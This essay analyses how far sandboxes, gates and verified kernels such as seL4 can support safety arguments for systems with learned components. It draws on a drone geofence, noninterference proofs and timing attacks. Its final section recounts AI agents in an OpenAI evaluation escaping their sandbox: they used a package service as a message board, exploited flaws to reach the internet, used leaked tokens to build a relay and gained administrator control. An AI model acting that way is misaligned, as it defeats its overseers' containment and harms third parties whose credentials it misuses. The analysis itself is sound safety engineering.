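# What architectural separation can and cannot establish in arguments for hybrid system safety

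## Hybrid systems and the argument from separation

A hybrid system combines learned components with conventionally engineered ones. A learned component gets its behaviour from training, as does a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image or a language model that writes and runs code. The conventional parts around it, such as a braking controller, an operating system or a relay, follow a written specification. Control theorists use "hybrid system" in an unrelated sense, for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

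Most AI products are hybrids in this sense, in widely varying proportions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a range from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car is towards the first end, since it has plenty of traditional engineering around its learned perception. A general-purpose language model with a prompt and an interface for pressing buttons on a screen is at the second end.

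The learned part of a hybrid system makes it hard to show that the system is safe. Engineers justify critical software largely by showing that they understand how it works, and they mostly cannot do this for a large neural network. Many developers therefore leave the network's behaviour unexplained and base their safety argument on limits to what it can reach or cause. These limits are called architectural separation, and they take three main forms. A sandbox is an execution environment meant to confine a program to listed resources and channels. A module boundary divides a system into parts that interact only through a defined interface, so that, for example, a fault in a car's entertainment system has no route to the brakes. A deterministic gate, also called a guard, monitor or shield, is a conventionally programmed check that allows, blocks or replaces a component's actions.

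Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one example. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, its sandbox lets the agent read and write in the current working directory and blocks it from modifying files anywhere else. Internet traffic has to go through a proxy server outside the sandbox, a deterministic gate that restricts which domains a process can contact. Anthropic concludes that even a successful prompt injection (text planted by an attacker to redirect the agent) "cannot impact overall user security". This conclusion depends on the sandbox and proxy, not on how well the model resists injection.

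A developer who can show that an opaque network is properly separated from the safety function may be able to use it even when no known method could assure the network itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, contains an example scheme that classifies AI technology by its use and by how far existing safety standards can cover it. Class III is technology for which neither the existing standards nor any known supplement to them is adequate. The scheme lists no adequate methods known in 2024 for Class III at any usage level except Level D, where the AI has no impact on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". At Level D, the ordinary concepts of risk reduction apply whatever the class, and the component may continue learning in operation, which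 the scheme allows at no other level. The report's example of Level D is separation by a sandbox or a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer).

### Structural and behavioural evidence

Structural evidence comes from proof, analysis or inspection of how the parts connect and what the boundaries and gates do, while behavioural evidence comes from tests, evaluations and operating records of what the learned component does.

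Anthropic draws much the same line for its own agents. It writes that system prompts, classifiers and changes to training "shape only what the agent tends to do" and do not determine what it is capable of doing. Its figures for these defences are fairly typical behavioural evidence. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in around 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. An automatic check in Claude Code caught about 83% of overeager actions before they took effect.

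The jump from 0.1% to 5% matters because a measured tendency holds only under the conditions of the measurement, and a patient attacker can change those conditions. A structural claim, if it is true, does not weaken with repeated attempts. If no wire runs from the network to the brakes, the hundredth attempt fails like the first. However, a wiring diagram does not show whether the network does its own job well.

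### How an assurance case works

Safety engineers use evidence of either kind in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. An assurance case for a safety claim is called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that a safety case has to cover a given application in a given operating environment, from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

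A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. The top claim is usually something like "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague for any single test to support or refute. In the argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, the engineer breaks this claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. Each step also needs a side claim explaining why the sub-claims together are enough.

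The fourth ingredient is the defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the grounds for believing it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask that a finished case refute every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. They see complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the whole practice.

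NASA's Langley Research Center, for example, built a prototype unit called Safeguard to enforce geofences, which are boundaries that a drone must not cross. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe it in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as a separate box, independent of the autopilot, that tracks the drone's position and can signal for the motors to stop. Suppose the claim is that Safeguard's software correctly judges whether a position lies inside a permitted area. The evidence is a test suite of 500 polygons with 200 points each, 100,000 points in all, on which the NASA team compared the code with a mathematical specification. Where the two disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

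The test measured agreement on those points. An operator wants to know that rounding errors will never let a drone out by a distance that matters. To infer this from the test, we also need to claim that the 500 polygons are like the ones operators will load. One undercutting defeater is that a farmer's field along a winding river might have a far more intricate outline than anything in the suite. This is a reason to think the test was uninformative, but not a reason to think the software is wrong about the field. A flight log that showed a drone outside its area while the software reported it inside would be a rebutting defeater, which is much more serious. The engineers could address the undercutting defeater by adding such outlines to the suite or by limiting how complicated an outline the unit accepts.

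Learned components make this method harder to apply. Lee and colleagues point out that classical cases assume well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. The firm that owns the model may also update it without telling the firm that built a product on it. Each of these problems is a persistent defeater in a case that relies on the model's behaviour. Much of the appeal of separation lies in the prospect of removing that behaviour from the case.

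### Dependability and trustworthiness

There is some dispute about how far a hybrid system's safety argument should avoid relying on the learned component. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches. Under the dependability perspective, developers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that guard it, some of which are conventional and highly assured. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they seek assurance of the learned component itself through better training, testing and analysis.

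In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby recast the contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI", and favour the first. They argue that aligning an opaque model is an intractable problem, and urge engineers to treat the model as an untrusted black box with external checks at run time. They compare relying on fine-tuning the model for protection to setting a fox to guard the henhouse. Critical systems may need failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, and in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* they judge that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) deliver very low confidence. They also argue that checking a result is often much simpler than producing it, so engineers can build the checker to a standard they could never reach for the producer.

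The case for guarding requires only that engineers can assure a small gate better than a large network, which few people would deny. It does not require that alignment be intractable. The more serious difficulty is that a suitable gate may not exist. Sometimes the gate would itself need machine learning to perceive what it has to check. For general-purpose agents, there may be no written standard of correctness for a gate to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that some harms come from what a model can do and involve no malfunction, as when it competently answers somebody who wants to build a biological weapon.

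For reasons like these they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, with real systems in between. Claude Code is a fair example, since Anthropic both confines the agent and trains the model to resist attack. For any given system, it is useful to know which safety claims depend on separation and which depend on the model, and writing out the argument from separation in full is the way to find out.

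### The argument in six premises

Developers rarely write this argument out in full. The version below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any standard. It has six premises and addresses one hazard at a time, where a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm.

1. Channels: the hazard can be reached only by listed paths.
2. Mediation: every such path passes the boundary or gate.
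3. Correctness: the boundary or gate meets its specification.
4. Inputs: the data that the gate receives about the world are accurate.
5. Sufficiency: whatever the gate permits is safe.
6. Persistence: all this stays true as the system, the component and the attackers change.

The conclusion is that the hazard will not occur, whatever the learned component does. Suppose that the premises hold and the hazard occurs. By Channels, it came about through an action on a listed path. By Mediation, that action passed through the gate. By Correctness, the gate allowed it only because it satisfied the gate's rule on the available data. By Inputs, those data matched the world, so the action actually satisfied the rule. By Sufficiency, any action that satisfies the rule is safe, which contradicts the supposition. Persistence extends the result from the time of the analysis to the later period when people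 rely on it.

The reasoning is deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, so all the doubt lies in the premises. One example is a drone with a neural network autopilot, flying over farmland inside a virtual fence that a unit like Safeguard enforces by conventional navigation. NASA had cheap commercial autopilots in mind, but these also lack a record of safety assurance, and the structure of the argument is the same. The hazard, that the drone flies into prohibited airspace, is realistic. In August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned American military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

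Dill and colleagues propose nine criteria for an assured geofence, and two of them concern channels that a designer could easily leave off the list by assuming that only the motors can take the drone over the boundary. Parts that break away at high energy may land outside the boundary even if the drone stays inside. Electrical interference, including interference from the drone's own equipment, may degrade the fence unit, so a fault elsewhere on board could contribute to an escape even if every command to the motors is normal.

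Security engineers call the second premise complete mediation, and on a drone it depends largely on wiring. Safeguard produces a warning signal and a termination signal. The warning can go to the autopilot so that the network can turn the drone back, but nothing forces it to. The termination signal has to act on the motors directly. In NASA's flight trials, the team connected the warning line to the autopilot. They connected the termination line to a forced-landing system or a power cut-off on some flights and left it unconnected on others. When it was unconnected, Mediation was false even though the drone carried the same verified software. Most commercial geofences are weaker by design because they run on the autopilot's own processor and operating system and use its sensors, so they fail if the autopilot fails.

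Safeguard's correctness depends on geometry and some physics. It surrounds the permitted area with a hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Inside this is a terminate boundary, set back by a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. Further inside is a warning boundary, whose distance from the hard boundary scales with ρε, where ρ is a factor greater than one that the operator chooses. Safeguard recalculates ε throughout the flight. For example, ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone moving at 15 metres per second at a height of 60 metres takes roughly 3.5 seconds to fall and travels about 52 metres. With ρ at 1.5, the warning would come about 79 metres from the hard boundary. If ε is a true upper bound and the motors stop on command, the drone comes down inside the hard boundary.

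The evidence for the software is good by drone industry standards but incomplete. Safeguard's methods include ray casting, which decides whether a point is inside a polygon by drawing a line outwards from the point and counting the edges it crosses. The NASA team used an interactive theorem prover to prove many of the core functions correct, including the check for whether a ray crosses an edge. But the proofs concern exact real numbers, while the code uses rounded ones, and a complete proof of the ray-casting method would be much harder. The test suite of 500 polygons is meant to narrow the gap between what was proved and the code. Dill and colleagues say that nobody can ensure complete correspondence between requirements, specification and code.

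The fence's calculations are useful only if the boundary map and the drone's position are accurate. For the map, the team borrowed the data-quality standards of commercial aviation. Satellite navigation suffers from jamming, weak signals and reflections off buildings, so Safeguard carries its own high-grade receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, with provision for a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters. None of this involves machine learning. The drone is a favourable example because conventional instruments can determine its position, whereas they could not recognise a child.

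The argument also needs the premise that staying inside the fence is safe. This is nearly true in NASA's scenarios, where the drone sprays uninhabited fields or carries cargo along uninhabited corridors, and a crash there hurts nobody. Over a town, a drone could do a great deal of harm without leaving the fence, and cutting its motors to keep it inside could itself cause harm, so Dill and colleagues suggest parachutes or other policies for such places. The record of aviation suggests that this premise deserves more suspicion than Correctness. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft came from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not deal with the hazards, and they cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, whose designers had not dealt with the fault of a single sensor.

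The nine criteria cover persistence least well. They require timely boundary data, but none covers an operator fitting a heavier payload that carries the drone farther after a power cut, or the council opening a footpath across the field. For systems of this kind, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes tying the claim to particular system and model versions and a particular operating domain, and stating in advance which changes call for restriction or fresh validation. For the fenced drone, those changes should include a heavier payload and the footpath, but need not include retraining the network, provided that it still has no route past the fence.

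### What the conclusion covers

None of the six premises requires the network to fly well, so the argument would still hold if a program that sends random commands to the motors replaced the network. The argument's main attraction is that the developer can retrain the network every night, or buy it from a supplier who explains nothing, without weakening the case for the fence. Dill and colleagues hope that it will also be far cheaper to certify one small unit to aviation standards than to certify the whole drone.

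If the fence can fail, the safety argument is not completely independent of the network's behaviour. If the fence fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act, a network that reaches the terminate boundary on one flight in a hundred will escape about once in a million flights, while one that reaches it on every flight will escape about once in 10,000. The Bureau of Indian Standards' report places AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system at Usage Level C, where the AI has an indirect impact, so by that test the drone's network does not belong at Level D. A developer can still keep the network out of the argument by assuming that it reaches the boundary on every flight and claiming only the rate of one escape in 10,000. Claiming a better rate requires evidence of how often the network reaches the boundary.

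Even a perfect fence establishes only that the drone stays inside it. Dill and colleagues name two other hazards that dominate concern about drones: collision with other aircraft and loss of the control link. A drone can hit a crop-duster or a farm worker without going near the boundary. To claim that the drone is safe, a developer has to add either a separate argument for each remaining hazard or a guarantee that nothing inside the fence can be harmed. Anthropic's sentence about Claude Code has the same gap. The sandbox gives the agent write access to the working directory, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can still corrupt or delete the user's project, and most users would count that as an impact on their security.

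## Isolation that has been proved, and what the proof assumes

NASA's Safeguard is a separate box, but many hybrid systems have no room or budget for one, so the learned component shares a processor and memory with the software meant to restrain it. Software then has to provide the separation, and someone has to show that it works as well as a physical gap would. Computer scientists have worked on this since the early 1970s, and they now have a machine-checked proof for one operating system kernel, seL4. Such a proof is about the strongest structural evidence for isolation available.

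### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from touching files unrelated to its task, but it may still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson called the leaking of data the confinement problem. He set aside the danger of bad work because he saw no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program.

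Some of Lampson's example leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read. Less obviously, the service can encode data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. If the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, the service can send a bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner can receive the bit by trying to write to the file. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a program running alongside can detect the changes in speed. This last channel is noisy and probably slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through as long as the effect was not zero.

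Lampson sorted these paths into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. (A side channel is any unintended path for information, including one that leaks data without the victim's cooperation.) A program that never called another program would be confined, but it could not use the operating system. In practice the customer has to trust the operating system, whose designers must list and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The Channels premise in the argument from separation depends on this step, which was already the hard part in 1973.

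By 1981 several groups had tried to put everything critical to security into a small kernel that enforced one policy on all other software, but real systems kept needing exceptions. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Its kernel let information flow only from the less classified system to the more classified one. Messages going the other way needed a human officer's approval and went through special processes that were allowed to break the kernel's rule. Engineers then had to verify these processes as well as the kernel. The two together formed the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the isolation to hold, and nobody had stated precisely what to prove about it.

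Rushby proposed starting with components in separate boxes. His main example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives readable messages from the computer, and a "black" component sends them out onto the network. Message bodies pass from red to black through an encryption unit, but headers bypass it because the network must read them to route the messages. The red software is too large and complex to verify, much like a neural network, so Rushby puts a small program called a censor in the bypass to check that whatever passes looks like a header. If the components sit in separate boxes joined only by these wires, the censor is the only software that needs to be verified.

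A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. It gives each component an environment indistinguishable from a private machine and provides only the listed wires. The security policy stays in components such as the censor, so the kernel can be very small. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment built one at Malvern that ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory. Rushby proposed verifying such a kernel by checking how every operation affects each component's view of the machine. When the machine does something for red, red's view must change exactly as it would on a private machine, and black's view must not change at all. Further conditions cover input and output devices.

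### Noninterference

A year later, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the idea its standard form in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The test is to take a history of actions, delete everything the first group did, and run what remains. If the second group then sees a different output, the first group interfered.

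Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts the condition in a compact form. Let α be any sequence of actions from the starting state, and let a be a further action by component v. Write out(α, a) for the output that v sees on performing a after α. Write purge(α, v) for what is left of α after deleting every action by a component that must not interfere with v. The system is secure if, for every α and every a,

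out(α, a) = out(purge(α, v), a).

Suppose a drone's neural network and its fence program share one computer and a pool of two free memory blocks. Either can request a block, and the system replies "granted" or "refused". The policy is that the network must not interfere with the fence. In one history, the network requests a block twice and then the fence requests one. The fence's request is refused, but it would be granted if the network's two requests were deleted from the history. The network has therefore interfered with the fence, even though it never accessed the fence's memory and broke no access rule. If the fence needed that block to load a new boundary, it couldn't load it. Giving each program its own block removes the difference in every history.

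The condition compares each history with another that may never have happened, so nobody can establish it by watching a single run. Verifiers replace it with conditions on single steps, called unwinding conditions. They decide which parts of the system's state belong to each component's view. They then show that v's outputs depend only on v's view, that two states that look the same to v still look the same to v after the same action, and that an action by a component forbidden to interfere with v does not change v's view. Induction on the length of the history gives the full condition. In the memory pool, the reply to the fence depends on the number of free blocks, so that number belongs to the fence's view. The network's request changes that number, which violates the third condition.

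A hybrid system rarely needs to prohibit all influence between components. In an encryption device, red must influence black for any message to leave, but it may do so only through the encryption unit or the bypass. This policy is called intransitive because red may influence the bypass and the bypass may influence black, but red may not influence black directly. The ordinary test deletes all of red's actions before checking black's outputs, so even a correct device fails it. Haigh and Young solved this by deleting an action only if no permitted chain of later actions could have carried its effect to the observer.

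Rushby illustrates this with a small machine that has three registers, all starting at zero. U sets the first register to 1, V sets the second to 2, W stores their sum in the third, and X reports the third. The policy lets U and V influence X only through W. After U and V act, X reports 0, and deleting their actions changes nothing. After the sequence U, W, V, X reports 1, and it still reports 1 if V's action is deleted, because V acted too late for W to pass anything on. If a faulty machine let X add the first two registers itself, X would report 3 after U and V act but 0 with their actions deleted, so the test would reveal the forbidden path. If U and V represent the outputs of a learned component, W a deterministic gate, and X the motors, then intransitive noninterference is a formal version of the Mediation premise.

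These definitions took some time to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of intransitive policies was incorrect. Other researchers found a subtle flaw in Rushby's 1981 method for verifying the permitted channels, though his method for complete separation held up. Rushby argued that a central theorem of Haigh and Young's was probably false, and he checked the proof of his replacement theorem by computer.

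### The seL4 proofs

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps that part small and runs device drivers and file systems outside it as ordinary programs. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that combine a reference to an object, such as a page of memory, with a set of rights over that object. A program with no capability for a page cannot access it.

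Researchers proved three main properties of the kernel. In 2009 they proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof took around 25 person-years. In 2011 they proved integrity, meaning that a running program can change the system's state only in ways its capabilities authorise, and that in a suitable configuration no program's authority ever grows. In 2013, *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proved confidentiality, as a form of intransitive noninterference, for all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code.

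They assume that, once the system has started, all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the entire system. This threat model suits the argument from separation very well, because a learned component can hardly be worse than the software they assume.

The paper illustrates the result with two partitions, each a group of programs with the memory and other objects assigned to them. Partition 2 can read one page of memory in Partition 1, and Partition 1 can send notifications to Partition 2. If the drone's fence runs in Partition 1 and the network in Partition 2, the fence can warn the network, as Safeguard warns an autopilot. By the integrity theorem, running the network changes nothing in the fence's partition, even during the network's calls to the kernel.

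The confidentiality theorem differs slightly from the deletion test. Partitions on the verified kernel take turns on a fixed schedule they may all know, so there is little point in hiding from one partition that another has run. Murray and colleagues instead compare two starting states that agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that may pass information to partition p, but can differ anywhere else. After any number of steps, the contents of p must be the same in both.

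The researchers proved integrity and confidentiality for the specification and used refinement to extend the results to the C code. A detailed description refines an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything the detailed one can do. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, gives the scheduler as an example. The abstract specification requires only that the scheduler pick some thread that is ready to run. A middle layer, derived from a Haskell version of the kernel, picks the first ready thread with the highest priority. The C code makes the same choice using optimised data structures. Each layer refines the one above, so whatever is true of every behaviour the abstract specification allows is also true of every behaviour of the C code.

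Refinement does not automatically preserve secrecy. If the specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, the C code could choose according to a secret bit and still refine the specification, but anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the bit. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues therefore defined noninterference to rule out specifications that leave open any choice a program can observe. Making the specification precise enough took about 23 of the 51 person-months spent on the confidentiality proof. The work also revealed channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object only when the last capability for it is gone, so a program that deletes its own capability may find out whether another partition still holds one.

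The last step goes from C to the binary that the processor runs. On some architectures, automatic tools prove that the compiled binary implements the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs began on 32-bit Arm processors and later extended to others. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) reports that the verification company completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, in August 2026. It had already proved functional correctness and integrity there, so the main security proofs now cover AArch64. The claim covers the kernel's implementation code. Coverage varies by platform and configuration, so a developer who wants a guarantee about the binary has to check that the binary proof exists for the exact configuration in use.

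A further change in June 2026 made the result easier to apply. Previously, developers who wanted the information-flow guarantee had to fix the time allotted to each partition for the life of the system and compile the schedule into the kernel. A system can now load different verified schedules for different phases, such as start-up and normal operation.

### The assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real device. The hardware has to behave as the formal model predicts, which excludes tampering, faults and stray cosmic rays. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, which handle entry to the kernel and direct control of the hardware, have to be correct. So do about 1,200 lines of boot code. Experts have reviewed these parts by hand, but the proofs do not cover them.

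The assumption about direct memory access is probably the most awkward for hybrid systems. Some devices read and write memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the memory protection the kernel relies on. The proofs assume such devices are absent or do not misbehave, and a developer who includes one has to verify its driver too. The Malvern kernel banned direct memory access. Such a ban is hard to apply to a system with a large neural network, because the network usually runs on a graphics processor or similar accelerator that fetches its data this way. The network can stay outside the trusted computing base, but the accelerator's driver, which may be far larger than seL4, cannot. Murray and colleagues hoped that hardware limiting the memory each device can reach would eventually make it possible to relax the restriction on direct memory access.

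A configuration mistake can also leave a system unprotected even when the proof is valid. When seL4 starts, the first program has complete authority. The confidentiality theorem applies only after that program has created the partitions, handed out the right capabilities and deleted itself. If an integrator gives the network's partition write access to the fence's map, the kernel will let the network rewrite the map, even though every theorem still holds. For some platforms, seL4 has a verified program that sets up the system from a written description. In August 2026, Proofcraft had only started the corresponding proof for AArch64.

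The 2013 confidentiality theorem also requires device drivers to check repeatedly for new data, because using the kernel's interrupt service would create a channel between partitions. Developers must place spare copies of certain capabilities where no partition can delete them, so that deletion doesn't create a channel either. The theorem applies only to a single processor. Proofcraft has been extending the proofs to a design in which each core of a chip runs its own instance of the kernel, but seL4's ordinary multicore configuration remains unverified.

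seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. They did find small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore one. This is the developers' own count, but it agrees with what we would expect from the proofs, so an engineer with limited time should spend it on the assumptions.

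### Timing channels

One assumption on the list is known to be false. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel, and seL4's developers state that it does not. The model has memory and registers, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that it has no concept of time.

Liang describes a typical attack that this omission leaves open. A spy program and a victim program take turns on one processor. They share no memory, but they do share the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The spy fills the cache with its own data. When the victim runs, its data push out some of the spy's. The spy then reads its data back and times each read. A slow read shows that the victim used the corresponding part of the cache. If the victim's choice of addresses depends on a secret key, the spy can learn something about the key.

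Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, made such channels much more dangerous. Modern processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it does not. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache. The attacks time memory accesses to recover data from these traces, including data that a program has no right to read, even the kernel's. According to Liang, nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable.

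This refuted the inference from the seL4 theorem to the claim that no program on the device can learn another's secrets. It did not refute the theorem itself, which is about a mathematical model without cache timings. In an assurance case, a working attack would be a rebutting defeater for the claim about the device, but the claim about the model would stand.

How much this matters for safety depends on the hazard. The assumption about side channels is needed only for confidentiality, not for the integrity proof. The cache attacks above let a program read data but not write it, so a network that used one against the fence could not move the boundary. It might steal a password, however, which would be enough if the fence accepts new maps from anyone who holds that password. The network can also slow the fence down by filling the shared cache. Murray and colleagues note, too, that a partition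 on their kernel can overrun its turn by calling the kernel just before the turn ends. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a 10-millisecond delay, which a designer could easily add to the safety margin. But the designer needs an upper bound on the delay, which requires a separate timing analysis.

Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that ordinary modern hardware could not fully exclude timing channels, and that at best one could reduce how much information they carry. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge proposed that operating systems protect time much as they protect memory, and tested an implementation in seL4 on Arm and x86 processors. The implementation gives each domain, the group of programs to be isolated, its own share of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. At each switch between domains, it clears the smaller stores that it cannot divide.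 Some hidden state remained on those processors, so other researchers added an instruction to clear it to an open-source RISC-V processor. Liang reports that on this processor the method eliminates all known channels of this kind.

Such tests show only that the known attacks fail. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* explains that a proof would need hardware that satisfies a contract with the operating system, and few commercial processors come with one. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to extend seL4's existing information-flow proofs to time protection. As of November 2025, the central step was still missing, which is to prove that the kernel touches only memory belonging to the domain it is serving. This step is needed because dividing the cache restrains ordinary programs, but the kernel can reach any address. Liang reports that a first attempt broke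 large parts of the existing proofs. He demonstrated a different method on a small part of the kernel, but it rests on assumptions that other projects have yet to prove.

The experimental kernel also supports only a policy that forbids all information flow between domains. This suits a cloud provider whose customers distrust one another, but it would not suit the drone, because its fence has to send warnings to the network.

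### What crosses the permitted channels

If a device is configured correctly and meets the assumptions, the proofs support the claim that no code in the network's partition can alter the fence's program, map or stored position through memory, registers or calls to the kernel. That is most of what the Channels and Mediation premises require within the computer. The proofs only partly cover the Correctness premise, because the fence is a separate program running on the kernel, and a proof about seL4 is no evidence that the fence's geometry is right.

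The proofs do not establish that data sent over permitted channels are true. Suppose that a manufacturer moves a geofence that relies on the autopilot's sensors into its own seL4 partition and lets the network's partition send it the drone's position. If the network sends a false position well inside the boundary, the kernel delivers it intact, the geofence correctly processes it and does not intervene, and the drone flies out. Every theorem still holds, because none of them refers to the drone's position.

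Rushby made the same distinction in 1992. Noninterference can express the requirement that red reaches black only through the encryption unit and the bypass, but "it is a separate problem to specify what those components must do". A censor in the bypass can reject messages that do not look like headers, but it cannot stop red from hiding data in the parts of a genuine header that red is free to choose. Rushby claimed only that the censor could reduce the illicit traffic to an acceptable level.

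Lampson's other danger, a service that does its job badly, can also occur under perfect confinement. He found it somewhat reassuring that bad output, unlike a leak, leaves the customer with evidence to support a claim for restitution. That may be enough when the service miscalculates an invoice, but it does little to protect a farm worker from being hit by a drone.

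## Sandboxes around components that look for a way out

Very few learned components run on a verified kernel like seL4. Most run in containers or virtual machines, behind proxies and package servers, on operating systems with millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct. It is reasonable to place some trust in these tools, because they have confined ordinary programs for years and vendors patch the holes that people find. But an ordinary program rarely looks for holes unless somebody wrote it to. An AI agent that cannot finish its task may well start looking for them, as a large number of OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

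### The intended design

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how good the model is at attacking software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by submitting a "flag", data that it should only be able to get by breaking in. To find out the most a model can do, OpenAI runs the test without the filters that block such work in its products, so the test's safety depends on the sandbox.

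OpenAI describes this sandbox in its 2026 technical report on the incident. Each run had its own container, and separate controls limited what the container could reach over the network. The agents still needed to install software packages, which usually come from public servers. OpenAI ran an internal service, using a commercial product called Artifactory, to fetch packages so that the agents never had to contact the internet directly. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

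OpenAI's package service was one of the listed paths, and it also controlled what could pass along that path. The censor in Rushby's encryption device had the same role, but it was small enough to verify. The package service was a large product designed to distribute software. It had to accept requests from every agent, and it had its own route to the internet.

### The warnings in May and June

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the documents. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on the service asking any agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were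 using the service as a message board.

The message board required no software flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for downloading packages that also let them leave files others could read. The Channels premise was therefore false before any attack, since the design did not provide for a path from one agent to another. The service would have failed Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test because one agent's notes changed the list of files that another agent saw.

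By 26 May, agents had drawn partly on the notes to find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. This was a failure of Correctness, since the gate was passing requests it should have refused. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload that did have web access through the cache found six access tokens that users had left exposed online. The tokens were for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the agents used them to set up a relay on its servers. The Sufficiency premise was false for that workload if the cache's rules allowed this, and the Correctness premise was false if they forbade it.

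An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around this time. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the team did nothing in response.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test used another unknown flaw to turn their shared credential into an administrator's. Within days they could run their own commands on the package service. Mediation had then failed too, because the agents controlled the gate that was meant to confine them. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

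The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Investigators found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. The people leading incident response still did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

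The decision to resume is the clearest failure of Persistence in this episode. OpenAI had direct evidence that the boundary had been open for weeks, which in an assurance case is a rebutting defeater. It fixed the flaws it had found but kept relying on the same arrangement, with the same product as the only permitted way out. A new safety argument would have had to explain why a product that had just failed in more than one way had no other flaws that the same agents could find.

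### The intrusion at Hugging Face

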